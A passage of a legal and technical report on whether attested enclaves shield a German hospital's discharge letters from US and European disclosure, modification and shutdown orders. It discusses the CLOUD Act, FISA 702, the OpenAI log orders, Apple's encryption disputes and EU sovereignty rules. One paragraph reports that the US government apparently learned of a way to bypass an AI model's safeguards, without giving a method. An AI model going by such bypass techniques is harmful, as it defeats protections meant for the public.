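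But in most of these schemes the cloud company vouches for its own machines. The hospital learns that its letters are going to a server in the cloud company's building, where the company could have installed an interposer. TEE Anchor's threat model explicitly excludes supply-chain tampering and attackers with physical access to the organization's machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to an independent check, because outsiders confirm where each machine is. Some of its methods include tamper-evident radio tags, but a witness who saw the server only at registration can't rule out that a technician tampered with it later.

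### How much an attacker would have to do

Physical attacks are hard to scale. A technician who tampers with one server among thousands sees only the requests that happen to reach it. To read every customer's data, somebody would have to install devices in a large share of the servers, and a colleague could find any one of them. Confidential computing therefore probably makes indiscriminate physical surveillance difficult. A stolen attestation key would make indiscriminate surveillance much easier, but only against customers who don't check which machine they are using.

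If both companies cooperate, a state interested in one hospital might need to prepare only one server, because the companies could send everything from the hospital's account to it. A relay and anonymous credentials like WhatsApp's would make this harder.

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack might leave no trace the customer could find. After the DDRop team copied a VM's memory and restored its settings, the VM still passed attestation. The hospital would have to rely on someone inside the data center to find and report the device.

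## Orders to hand over or keep data

Premise 5, that nobody can make a provider disclose data it cannot read, is nearly true for letters in readable form. But an order can also demand ciphertext, keys or billing records, or forbid a company to delete data it would normally delete. What the hospital could lose depends on what the two US companies hold when an order arrives and what a court considers to be under their control.

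### Control instead of location

In 2013, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand over the contents, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The CLOUD Act of 2018 added section 2713, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, to title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under this section, a provider must preserve, back up or disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

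*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), an article co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, describes control, not location, as the deciding factor. An appeals court reasoned similarly in 1959 in *First National City Bank of New York v. Internal Revenue Service*, where a bank refused to produce records kept at its Panama branch. The court reasoned that an officer who could have the records sent to New York for the bank's own purposes could also have them sent for the government's. If the AI company's engineers can fetch a saved letter from Frankfurt to investigate a bug, the company can probably fetch it for a prosecutor too.

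US courts disagree, at least in civil cases, about whether control means the legal right to obtain data or the practical ability to obtain it. The two tests usually give the same result for an ordinary saved file, but they might not for an enclave. The hospital's contract could deny the AI company any right to the letters, and the company could be unable to read them today. But the company also writes the software, so it could release a version that copies out future letters. A prosecutor might call that a practical ability. No published decision seems to address this argument for an enclave, and a court that accepted it would in effect be ordering the company to write new software, which premise 6 covers.

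The statute covers electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer computer storage or processing to the public. The cloud company is almost certainly a remote computing service. The AI company probably is too, because it processes data that customers send it, although Congress wrote the definition in 1986 and courts have rarely had to apply it to language models. The statute can also cover a European company that does enough business in the United States to be subject to US jurisdiction, so buying the service through a European reseller would not necessarily avoid the statute.

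The CLOUD Act did not lower the standard of proof. Suppose US prosecutors suspect one of the hospital's patients of fraud and want the patient's discharge letter. They would normally need a warrant to get the contents of a stored letter under section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, and a judge would have to find probable cause to issue one. They can ask a provider to preserve existing records while they apply. The U.S. Code's *Backup preservation* also lets an agency that uses certain subpoenas or court orders require the provider to back up the material the agency wants.

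### A way to object that is closed to Germany

The CLOUD Act gives providers one new ground for resisting an order. Under section 2703(h), a provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and lives outside the US, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs the needs of the investigation against the foreign government's interests and the penalties the provider might face.

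A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act. The agreement with the United Kingdom has been in force since October 2022 and the one with Australia since January 2024. In late 2025 the EU was still negotiating, and Germany had no agreement of its own. Without an agreement, the AI company can't use section 2703(h) on the hospital's behalf, even if the order clearly conflicts with German law. It could still rely on comity, an older doctrine under which US judges consider foreign law but don't have to defer to it.

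The agreements also let the partner country's authorities send orders directly to US companies. Under the Act, an agreement may neither require providers to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it. This only partly supports premise 5, because a country's domestic law may still require more.

### Section 702 after its repeal

Intelligence agencies have also been able to collect data without individual warrants. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allowed them to target people who were not US persons and whom they reasonably believed to be abroad, in order to collect foreign intelligence. A special court approved the program's procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government could then direct companies to assist without asking the court about each target. Most of the hospital's patients would be eligible targets, but few would interest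 an intelligence agency, perhaps a defense minister recovering from surgery.

In 2024, Congress expanded the definition of a covered company to include, with some exceptions, any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. A cloud company has this access even when its machines run enclaves it cannot read.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), directives already issued remain in effect until they expire, companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can hold companies that refuse in contempt. The court had already renewed its approval through March 2027, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against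 Extension*. McDaniel reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) that some lawmakers feared companies would challenge the directives, but that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. That expectation has a precedent from 2008, when the same court upheld its power to enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

At the end of 2026, the hospital should therefore treat section 702 as still operating. Once the existing approval runs out, unless Congress has replaced it, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect most patients, but the protection may not last, because two Senate committee chairs asked the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

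### What European law forbids and what it demands

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts compliance with foreign orders for data, including those under the CLOUD Act, but does not block them all. Article 32 requires cloud companies to take technical, organizational and legal measures against foreign government access to data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order is recognized if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without one, a company facing such a conflict may comply only under certain conditions, for example that the order is specific and that a foreign court can review the company's objection.

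But Article 32 protects only non-personal data, such as the hospital's statistics on empty beds. The hospital's discharge letters come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 48 of the GDPR similarly denies automatic recognition to foreign orders that aren't based on an international agreement, though a transfer may still be lawful on other grounds.

Neither law can cancel a US warrant. Both can penalize the provider for obeying one, while a US court can penalize the provider for refusing. The provider therefore has good reason to want a system that leaves it with no readable data, and this may be the best legal argument for an enclave. It could then give the US court everything it holds without revealing any diagnosis.

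European authorities also have cross-border powers. Since August 18, 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge in one EU country order a provider's representative in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, wherever the server is. An order for the contents of communications generally requires an offense with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge in Lyon investigating a doctor could therefore send an order to the AI company's representative in Dublin, but would normally have to approach the hospital first, because the hospital decides how its letters are used.

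The regulation's preamble distinguishes ciphertext from readable content more clearly than US law does. Providers must produce the data whether or not it is encrypted, but the regulation doesn't require them to decrypt it. It covers only data that exists when the order arrives, and it doesn't authorize interception. Among general online services that store or process users' data, it covers only those for which storage is a defining component. An AI service that summarizes a letter and keeps nothing might therefore fall outside the regulation. The rules are only months old, and no court seems to have decided this question.

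### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data, entrusted to it through a public purchasing body, to US authorities without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded.

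The answer was predictable from section 2713, but it is still useful evidence. Cloud companies often advertise European data centers as a form of protection, and a senior employee of one such company conceded under oath that storage in Europe does not guarantee that protection. If the hospital's contract promises only that the letters stay in Frankfurt, it does not cover who can demand them.

Carniaux's answer concerned Microsoft's legal duties and doesn't show what Microsoft could produce from a system it cannot decrypt. A better indication is what happened when a US grand jury demanded records about two Signal users in 2016. The organization behind Signal could supply only the time one account was created and when it last connected. It could not supply messages because it had none that it could read.

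### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-documented test of what a court can demand from an AI company is a private copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work. The CLOUD Act played no part in the dispute, but the rules for US civil cases also require a party to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control".

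#### The order to stop deleting

OpenAI was routinely deleting some conversations, including those that users had asked it to delete. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. She was not satisfied with its later answers. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

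District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. On that reasoning, OpenAI also had to keep deleted chats that had nothing to do with copyright, such as a conversation about an illness.

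OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, by agreement between the parties. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to preserve data from accounts linked to certain website domains, wherever the users were. The parties negotiated the European exception without a ruling that European law prevailed. Before the duty ended, the preservation order had covered European users' chats for more than four months.

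#### The demand for 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to see the conversations. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered up to 20 million, and the publishers asked for 120 million before accepting 20 million. The publishers then expected to receive the whole sample, but OpenAI said it had agreed only to search the sample and produce the relevant chats.

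OpenAI (2025) told the court that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations had any particular connection to their work, which would be 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI also argued that removing names and contact details doesn't make a conversation harmless. That argument would be fairly strong for a discharge letter, since a neighbor might recognize the patient from a rare diagnosis and an admission date.

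Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that even those without the publishers' content were relevant to OpenAI's defenses. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material. The courts also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the conversations first, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied.

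The sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and those of ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. A strict confidentiality order governed who could see it. OpenAI's first version contained more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a further 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction to agree on a procedure for removing identifying details. Much of the material came from a store of 78 million conversations that, according to the publishers, OpenAI had already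 de-identified. OpenAI replied that these were copies of chats from the same pool as the original sample. Such copies are a risk for a hospital, because a provider may make them for its own testing and a court can order it to produce any of them.

#### Difficulty is not inability

OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only limited metadata, such as the date, remains searchable. It argued that retrieving them would be slow and expensive. This argument helped reduce the sample from 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million, but it did not defeat the demand. A court is likely to treat data as readable even if the company would need weeks of engineering work to read it.

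The publishers now dispute how great the difficulty was. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, they allege that OpenAI had search tools it did not disclose and that it continued to delete logs after Wang's order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that it destroyed virtually all logs from its API, the interface that connects customers' own software to its models, which the hospital would probably use. These are one side's claims. If they are right about the API logs, OpenAI may be penalized for a deletion that benefited its customers' privacy, and providers' lawyers will consider that risk when they next decide whether to delete or keep data.

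According to the same motion, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT Enterprise logs were not in its possession, custody or control. If courts accepted this argument, business customers would have strong protection without an enclave. But it looks weak wherever OpenAI's own systems can decrypt the logs, and no court seems to have adopted it.

As of November 2, 2026, the court had not yet ruled on the copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI had to disclose its users' conversations long before any ruling on whether it had broken the law.

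### If the conversations had run in an enclave

If ChatGPT had run in an enclave that kept no logs, OpenAI would have had almost nothing to preserve under Wang's May 2025 order, which covered output logs that OpenAI "would otherwise" have deleted. The later demands, including the one for a sample of 20 million logs, would have failed too, because there would have been no logs to hand over.

ChatGPT's users want to return to old conversations, however, so a realistic version would have saved them, encrypted with keys that only the users held. Wang could have ordered OpenAI to keep these billions of unreadable files and even to hand them over, but the publishers could not have searched them for copied articles without the users' keys. They would have had to ask individual users or rely on their own tests of ChatGPT. OpenAI would still have had records of who used the service and when.

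An ordinary machine without logs might have worked just as well for the hospital in this case. According to OpenAI, the preservation order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with a zero data retention agreement. The order's scope explains this more than any technical obstacle does. Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it planned to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An order could reach whatever is stored in that period.

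A court might also order a company to start keeping records it has never kept. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, film studios sued TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site that had its logging switched off. In 2007 a federal court in California held that data passing through the memory of the site's servers in the Netherlands was already stored information under the site's control, and ordered TorrentSpy to preserve and produce it.

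If other courts followed this reasoning, a provider with zero data retention on ordinary machines would have little basis for resisting an order to keep data, because it could comply by changing a setting. With an enclave, the AI company would have to release new software, which a hospital that checked measurements could refuse. An enclave therefore makes it much harder to comply secretly than a promise not to keep logs, as long as the hardware also measures the settings that control logging.

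### Orders for keys

If a company holds only ciphertext, investigators may demand the key. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one user of Lavabit, an encrypted email service, and a court ordered the company to hand over the private keys that protected all its users' connections. Lavabit's owner first supplied them on paper in tiny print. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, and he then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because Lavabit had failed to raise its objections in time, so the court largely left open how far such orders can go.

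If a provider supports customer-managed keys, as OpenAI does, a court could order it to use its permission to decrypt the letters and hand them over in readable form, so investigators wouldn't need the key. The hospital could stop this by revoking the key, but only if it knew about the order. US judges can forbid a provider to tell its customer, and the decryption requests would look like normal activity in the hospital's log.

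With an external key, the hospital could automatically refuse requests that carry Google Cloud's reason code for legal demands. This would work only if Google labeled those requests correctly and no readable data key remained in a cache.

### The hospital's letters under each kind of order

The table shows what the two US companies could produce between them. The entries apply if the hospital is outside the issuing court's reach, the enclave works as designed and keeps no logs, and the hospital controls the release of any key for saved letters. "Untested" means that no published court decision seems to have ruled on the point.

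| What the order demands | Ordinary cloud | Customer-managed key in the provider's service | External key | Attested enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content | Readable letters | Readable letters while the provider may use the key, ciphertext after revocation | Readable letters if the hospital's system approves or a data key is cached, otherwise ciphertext | Nothing if the enclave saves nothing, otherwise ciphertext |
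| Keys | The provider's keys, or letters decrypted with them | Usually no copy of the master key, but the provider can use it. Untested: an order to override the hospital's key policy | Cached data keys at most | None outside the enclave. Untested: an order to extract them |
| Metadata | Account, times and amount of use | The same, plus records of key use | The same, plus records of key requests | Account, times and amount of use |
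| Future content | Readable letters, through interception or an order to keep logs | Readable letters, because the model processes them in ordinary memory | Readable letters, for the same reason | Ciphertext. Untested: an order to change the software so that it copies letters |

If a hospital stores its summaries itself and has a reliable zero data retention agreement, the provider has no stored content to hand over, whichever kind of machine runs the model. This limits the enclave's advantage in the first row. Its main legal advantage is in the last row, because the three other arrangements all expose new letters as the model reads them. US law sets a higher bar for intercepting communications than for obtaining stored ones, but a wiretap order can require a company's technical help, which would yield encrypted traffic if the model runs in an enclave.

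Several entries in the enclave column are untested because few disputes about enclaves have reached a court, at least publicly. Courts may well accept that a company cannot produce what it cannot read, as with Signal. They may be less patient with a company that wrote the software, runs the service and says it set things up so that it cannot help. The entries also describe only what companies can do without attacking their own machines. A cloud company might be able to read more with a cheap interposer, but no court seems to have decided whether a disclosure order could require it to install one.

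Metadata is available in every column, but it would be of little use against the patient suspected of fraud, because it shows that the hospital's account sent a letter but not which patient's letter it was.

### Asking the hospital instead

US prosecutors who got only ciphertext from the companies could still ask Germany for help under mutual legal assistance treaties, and a German court could order the hospital to produce the letter. This is slower than serving a warrant on a US company, but a judge would decide under German rules on medical confidentiality. With some exceptions, those rules protect much of a doctor's file from seizure in a case against the patient.

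German authorities and private parties can also seek records from the hospital directly. A patient who sues over a failed operation can have the court order the hospital to produce the file, and a regulator may inspect records after a series of deaths. An enclave in Frankfurt doesn't affect these demands, because the hospital has the original letters.

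## Orders to change or cut off a service

Premise 6 is that nobody can make the provider alter the system so that the provider can read the data. A modification order might require a new release of the enclave's software that copies one hospital's letters to an ordinary server. "We can't read the letters" is a good answer to a disclosure order but not to a modification order, because the company that writes the software could probably make them readable within weeks.

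Courts have publicly ruled on few such orders. The two best-known disputes involve Apple, which had designed its iPhones and one kind of online backup to block its own access to users' data.

### Apple and the FBI

After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had an iPhone used by one of the dead attackers, but not its passcode. The phone imposed delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten of them. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that would remove these limits and work only on this phone. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

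The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it was, and whether investigators could manage without its help. Apple argued that Congress had never let courts order a company to create new software, that the software would endanger other phones, and that forcing a company to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech.

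No court settled the argument. The day before a hearing in March, the government announced that an outside party might be able to open the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. Another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, had already refused a similar request in a drug case. That had looked like the easier case for the government, because the phone ran older software and Apple could extract its data without writing anything new. But a magistrate judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts, and the government abandoned its appeal after someone supplied the passcode.

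In 2018, Reuters reported that US prosecutors had tried to make Facebook wiretap encrypted voice calls on its Messenger app, and that a judge had refused to hold the company in contempt. The ruling might have clarified the law, but the courts kept the reasoning sealed, so an AI company that received a similar order could not cite it.

US wiretap law requires companies to give technical assistance, as long as it interferes with their services as little as possible. In 2003 a federal appeals court rejected an order that had turned an in-car assistance system into a listening device, because the eavesdropping stopped the system from working for the driver. Software that secretly copied the hospital's letters would not affect the summaries, so this precedent may help the government more than the AI company.

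### Britain's notices to Apple

The United Kingdom has a more explicit power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or maintain the ability to help with investigations. This can include the ability to remove encryption applied by the company or on its behalf. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company must not reveal that it exists. The authorities still need a warrant or similar approval to access anyone's data.

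In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. With the setting on, the keys for most stored data exist only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt that data. Apple withdrew the setting from the UK and did not announce a way around the encryption. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that the withdrawal appears to have been enough to comply.

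After objections from senior US politicians, the UK reportedly withdrew that notice and issued another. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new demand as limited to UK users. The earlier one reportedly covered users everywhere, so it could have exposed a German patient's backup. A court dismissed Apple's first legal challenge, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, and Apple has since brought a second.

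The government refused for almost two years to confirm that any notice existed. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, upheld that refusal in February 2026 (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). But on November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, stated that the government had given Apple a notice. It found that confirming this would not harm national security, partly because British newspapers had already cited government officials on the subject. The tribunal inferred that the government had authorized the officials to brief the newspapers, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

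The notice's text is still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and is expected to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the Act can be used to regulate the security features a company offers its customers. It also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". As of November 21, new UK users still could not turn the setting on. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

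Apple's human rights argument has a strong precedent. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about a Russian order to the messaging service Telegram, the European Court of Human Rights held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate where it would weaken encryption for all users. The ruling could help an AI company that runs the same enclave software for every customer, though it might not help against an order for software that copies letters from one named account.

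The British dispute shows that a state can get strong encryption withdrawn from millions of people before any court has ruled on whether the demand is lawful. If the AI company responded the same way and switched off its enclaves, the hospital's computer would find no valid attestation and stop sending letters. Letters already deleted would be safe, but the doctors would have no summaries.

German courts can also order a provider to change its service. In 2020, a court in Cologne ordered Tutanota, an encrypted email service based in Hanover, to build a function for monitoring one customer's mailbox. Ordinary emails reached Tutanota in readable form, so it could copy new ones before encrypting them. It could not decrypt emails that users had encrypted end to end. A German judge might see a similarity to an AI service that has to decrypt each letter to summarize it.

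### Four places to apply pressure

An order to change an enclave service can go to someone other than the AI company. The table covers the case where the hospital checks attestations and accepts only software versions listed in a public release log.

| Who receives the order | What it might require | Would attestation or the log reveal it? | Could a secrecy rule hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, which controls releases | An enclave version that copies letters | Yes, as a new measurement, but not what the change does | It could hide the reason for the release, but not easily the release itself |
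| Cloud company, which controls the premises | Tampering with a server | Probably not | Yes, if the staff involved stay silent |
| Chip maker, which holds the signing keys | A false certificate or weakened firmware | Probably not | Yes |
| Developer of the client application | A version that skips the checks | Not unless outsiders also monitor the client | Yes, if the hospital installs updates without reviewing them |

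The protection is strongest at the AI company's release process. The 2016 order required signed software for one phone, the kind of special version a release log is supposed to expose. A judge can forbid the company to explain the release, but the new hash would still have to appear in the log.

A state could try to get past reviewers by ordering a subtle flaw instead of an obvious copying function. Reviewers might miss the flaw or take it for an ordinary mistake. The AI company could also hide the change in a security update, which reviewers may not see until weeks later. Meta's rules for Private Processing allow this delay.

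The log helps a company that wants to resist an order. The company could tell a judge that complying requires a public release to every customer, which makes the burden heavier and secrecy harder to maintain. That argument is weaker if the version released to everyone can treat one account differently, so a provider that expects such orders has good reason to keep its software from identifying which customer sent a letter.

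Orders concerning the premises are harder to detect. A server tampered with using a device like DDRop can still pass attestation, and a list of authorized machines would not help, because the server would be on it. Such an order would have to overcome the cloud company's objection to being made to attack its own product, and no published decision seems to have tested that objection.

A chip maker could do the most damage, because it could certify a false key or sign altered firmware. AMD's attestation reports identify firmware by version number, so weakened firmware with the same number might produce a normal-looking report. Checking the chip's identifier against a list would stop a careless forgery, but not if the chip maker reused a listed machine's identifier.

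No court is publicly known to have ordered a chip maker to do this. AMD would have a stronger argument than Apple had in 2016 that it was too far removed from the investigation, because it sold a processor to a cloud company and has never dealt with the hospital. The order would also place an enormous burden on other customers, who all rely on the same root key. But a judge would decide whether to accept these arguments, possibly in a closed hearing. Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust would force a state to compel at least two companies. That would offer more protection if the suppliers were not all in the same country, but Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Google are all subject to US courts.

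The client application is the easiest part for the hospital to protect. If the hospital writes its own client or reviews an open-source one, no order to the AI company can remove the checks.

As a statement of law, Premise 6 is therefore false in the United Kingdom, where the statute expressly provides for such orders, and unresolved in the United States. The hospital's best protection is technical, and it protects much better against changes to the AI company's software than against changes to the hardware.

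### The June 2026 shutdown

Encryption can prevent a state from reading the letters, but the state may still be able to stop the hospital from using the model.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no details of the national security concern, but the company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

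Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through a cloud platform also lost access. ActuIA reports that AWS confirmed it had revoked access for all users in all regions. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a hospital could have switched to an older one if its software and approvals allowed it.

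The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, after 19 days, and to the cloud platforms soon afterward. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was restored first to a set of US organizations, after the government gave its approval on June 26, while talks about other partners, including foreign ones, continued.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Washington had for the first time effectively used what some called a "kill switch" over foreign access to US AI. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, used the same term. Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users. In his view, the government named foreigners because export control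 law, the strongest tool immediately available, applies to foreign persons. He found no equally clear power to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

Christakis is probably right about the motive, but his legal analysis is more worrying for the hospital than the "kill switch" headlines. If the easiest power to use applies only to foreigners, a German hospital is among those the US government can cut off most easily. Next time, a provider that can verify nationality might keep serving Americans and cut off only foreigners.

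An enclave would not have shortened the interruption. A system that hides its users' identities, as WhatsApp's does with relays and anonymous credentials, might even make a total shutdown more likely, because the provider could not cut off only the people named in the order.

Sanctions can have a similar effect on a single customer. After the US government sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft canceled his email account, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). Microsoft has said it never suspended its services to the court itself. Better encryption would have made the prosecutor's messages harder to read but would not have stopped Microsoft from canceling his account.

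### Ownership rules in France and the EU

Some European governments have concluded that sensitive services need a provider outside the reach of foreign law. France addresses this with SecNumCloud, a security qualification that its national cybersecurity agency awards to cloud services. Version 3.2 of the rules, from 2022, requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU. A single non-European shareholder may own at most 24% of the company, and all non-European shareholders together may own at most 39%. The provider may use a non-European supplier's technology only if the supplier has no technical means of obtaining customers' data.

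SecNumCloud therefore accepts technical barriers against a supplier but still requires European control of the provider. In December 2025, for example, the agency qualified S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales that runs Google's cloud software. Google can't get the data just by logging in, but S3NS depends on Google for updates.

An attempt to write similar ownership rules into an EU-wide certificate for cloud services stalled. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, described a draft that would have excluded companies with a controlling foreign parent from the certificate's highest level. The EU has still not adopted the certificate.

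On June 3, 2026, nine days before the directive to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* traces the approach to SecNumCloud. The table is based on the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and, for level 4, on Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

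| Level | Can a company under non-EU control qualify? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, through a company established in the EU | Infrastructure and customer data stay in the EU, unless the public body asks otherwise |
| 2 | Yes, with safeguards | Legal, technical and organizational measures prevent foreign access to data and foreign disruption of the service |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has approved its country | Staff are EU citizens, and an approved foreign company also needs safeguards like those at level 2 |
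| 4 | No | A "high" security certificate and effective control over all software components |

No level that requires freedom from foreign law accepts encryption or an enclave as a substitute. Level 2 comes closest. Its criteria name neither technology, but an enclave could plausibly count as one of the "technical" measures that prevent foreign access. An enclave would not be enough, because the provider must also prevent a foreign state or parent company from interrupting the service, and must not enforce foreign sanctions unless EU or national law permits them. It is hard to see how the European subsidiary of a US company could guarantee that after June 2026. The annexes do mention "secure execution environments", but as a subject for research on sharing industrial data.

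At level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country. One condition is that the country cannot compel cloud companies to degrade or disrupt their services. The directive to Anthropic would count against the United States, but the decision would be partly political.

The Act is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on November 18, and the Parliament and the member states must both approve it. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported a week earlier that members of the Parliament wanted the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies, so the levels may change.

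Each member state would assess which activities matter for public order, and that assessment would determine whether a public hospital needs more than level 1. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* names health as one possible sector. The scheme would not cover private hospitals at first, but Freshfields notes that the Commission could extend it to private companies in critical sectors.

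### For and against ownership rules

Ownership rules address problems that no enclave can solve. A European company with no US business has little reason to obey a US order to alter its software or cut off a customer. The rules also don't rely on chips being free of undiscovered flaws. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives market concentration as another reason for such rules: three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. A decision about any of the three could therefore affect a large part of Europe's public services at once.

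Opponents, most of them from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. The law firm CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* argues for rules that strengthen security without weakening innovation and competition. This objection has some merit for the hospital, which may get a weaker model or a less experienced security team if it can choose only European providers. European ownership also doesn't protect against a curious technician or an intruder, and the provider remains fully subject to European courts, as Tutanota found.

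Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve the status quo. They point out that about 70% of public sector activities would stay at level 1, and that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" products involving the large US companies.

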